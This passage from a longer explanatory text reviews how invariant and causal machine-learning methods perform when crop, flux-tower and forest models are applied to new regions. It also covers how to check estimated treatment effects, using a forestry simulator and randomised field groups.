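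IRM has often disappointed in practice. Its exact condition is too hard to compute, so people use approximations, and *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) found that the most common one does not reliably achieve invariance. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) reported that IRM averaged 61.6% accuracy across five standard collections of photographs, none of crops, compared with 63.3% for ordinary training. Even a good result in one new environment may be due to luck. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) searched for the worst environment consistent with a causal graph and the training data, and IRM did much worse there than in its published tests.

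The tests on vegetation used methods related to IRM. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests for models that face new conditions, includes a task of finding wheat heads in photographs. Ordinary training scored 77.1 on familiar sites and 51.2 on new ones. Group DRO, which focuses on the training environment with the largest error, scored 76.2 and 47.9.

*FLUXtrapolation* (Fries, Jung and colleagues, 2026) uses data from 207 towers, across many kinds of ecosystem, that measure the exchange of water and carbon between the land and the air. The researchers predicted these exchanges from 13 weather, site and satellite inputs in later years, at new sites and at the 40 hottest sites. For water loss, they scored each method's larger errors relative to those of linear regression, so linear regression itself scores zero.

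| Method | What it tries to do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CORAL | Make features vary together in the same way everywhere | 0.17 |
| Neural network | Ordinary training | 0.17 |
| XGBoost | Ordinary training | 0.16 |
| Group DRO | Reduce the error in the worst training environment | 0.02 |
| MMD | Make the features' whole distribution alike everywhere | −0.25 |

None of the special methods beat ordinary training. The failure of MMD fits a warning in *Invariant Risk Minimization* that matching distributions can enforce the wrong kind of invariance. Rainfall differs between regions, and a method that makes every region look alike may discard that information.

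The two-soil example suggests a more basic reason for these results. An ordinary model given both soil and nitrogen already learns the relation that holds in both districts, so an invariant method cannot improve on it. Without soil data, no method can learn that relation. Fries and colleagues make a similar point about their towers, where soil and undergrowth change the relation between inputs and outcome but are missing from the global data. Invariant methods can help only when the data include the causes along with other variables that could be mistaken for them. Even this advantage may shrink as training data become more varied, since *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction* (2026) proves that ordinary training can match invariant methods under certain conditions.

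Sitokonstantinou and colleagues consider restricting a model to direct causes too conservative for some problems. They suggest anchor regression, which also uses other inputs but gives them less weight.

Training models on the ways regions differ has worked for crop maps. Tong and Wang (2025), in *Invariant Features for Global Crop Type Classification*, collected 300,000 satellite samples from eight countries and trained a small network to recognise crops in countries outside its training data. They stretched, compressed and shifted the growing seasons in the training data and altered the brightness of the images, which raised accuracy by 7% when the training data had little variety. The network outperformed much larger models. Changing the season or brightness in the data does not change the crop type, so the network can safely learn to ignore these differences. A yield model still needs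 to account for season length, because a shorter season can mean less grain.

### Checking an effect that nobody can observe

A treatment's effect on a particular field is harder to check than a forecast, in the original region or a new one, because no field is both treated and untreated in the same season. The difference between two neighbouring plots is a poor estimate of that effect, as the maize trials in Ghana showed.

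Jackson, Snäll and colleagues (2025), in *Towards causal predictions of site-specific management effects in applied ecology*, avoided this problem by using a forestry simulator. For 1,806 pine plots in Sweden, it computed soil carbon in 2100 both with clearcutting and with the forest left alone. The team then hid one of the two results for each plot, since only one can be observed on a real plot, and used four methods to estimate the effect of protection on other plots. They did this 21,600 times, with 250 to 1,000 training plots, unequal groups of protected and clearcut plots, and protection assigned either at random or more often on moist soil.

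The X-learner, one of the methods from the cotton-sowing study, did best on average. The S-learner did worst, with a typical error 36% larger, and its estimates varied too little from plot to plot. It trains one model with the treatment as an ordinary input and compares the forecasts with and without it. Most yield models produce fertilizer recommendations this way. All four methods did better with more data, but all tended to underestimate the largest effects.

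How accurately a method estimated the size of effects was only weakly related to how well it found the best sites. The correlation between a method's typical error and its error in choosing which plots to protect was 0.21. An adviser with a budget for 50 fields needs a method that picks the best ones, while a farmer deciding whether a practice covers its cost needs an accurate estimate of the effect in tonnes. Jackson and colleagues recommend choosing a method for the decision at hand, and checking that the fields it ranks highest resemble fields in the training data.

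Unequal group sizes mattered most when the smaller group was also harder to predict. When 70% of plots were clearcut, the models had few protected plots to learn from, and the X-learner had its clearest advantage.

The methods did not consistently perform worse without soil moisture data, even though soil moisture had influenced which plots got protection. This is weak reassurance about hidden confounders, because moist plots were only twice as likely to get protection, whereas poor fields in the two-soil district were four times as likely to get nitrogen. The other inputs may also have carried some of the same information as soil moisture. The simulator also kept the climate constant, and its forests are probably simpler than real ones. Jackson and colleagues list spillovers among the complications that future tests should include.

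Researchers can check predicted gains on real farms for groups of fields, though not for single fields. Suppose a model predicts gains of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 t/ha for three groups of 100 fields that it has never seen, and a lottery assigns the treatment to 50 fields in each group. If yields within a group have a standard deviation of 1 t/ha, each measured gain has an uncertainty of about ±0.4 t/ha, which is small enough to distinguish the top group from the bottom one. If the measured gains were 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 t/ha, the model would be right about the average but would probably exaggerate the differences between fields, and the cooperative would have little reason to pay for field-by-field advice.
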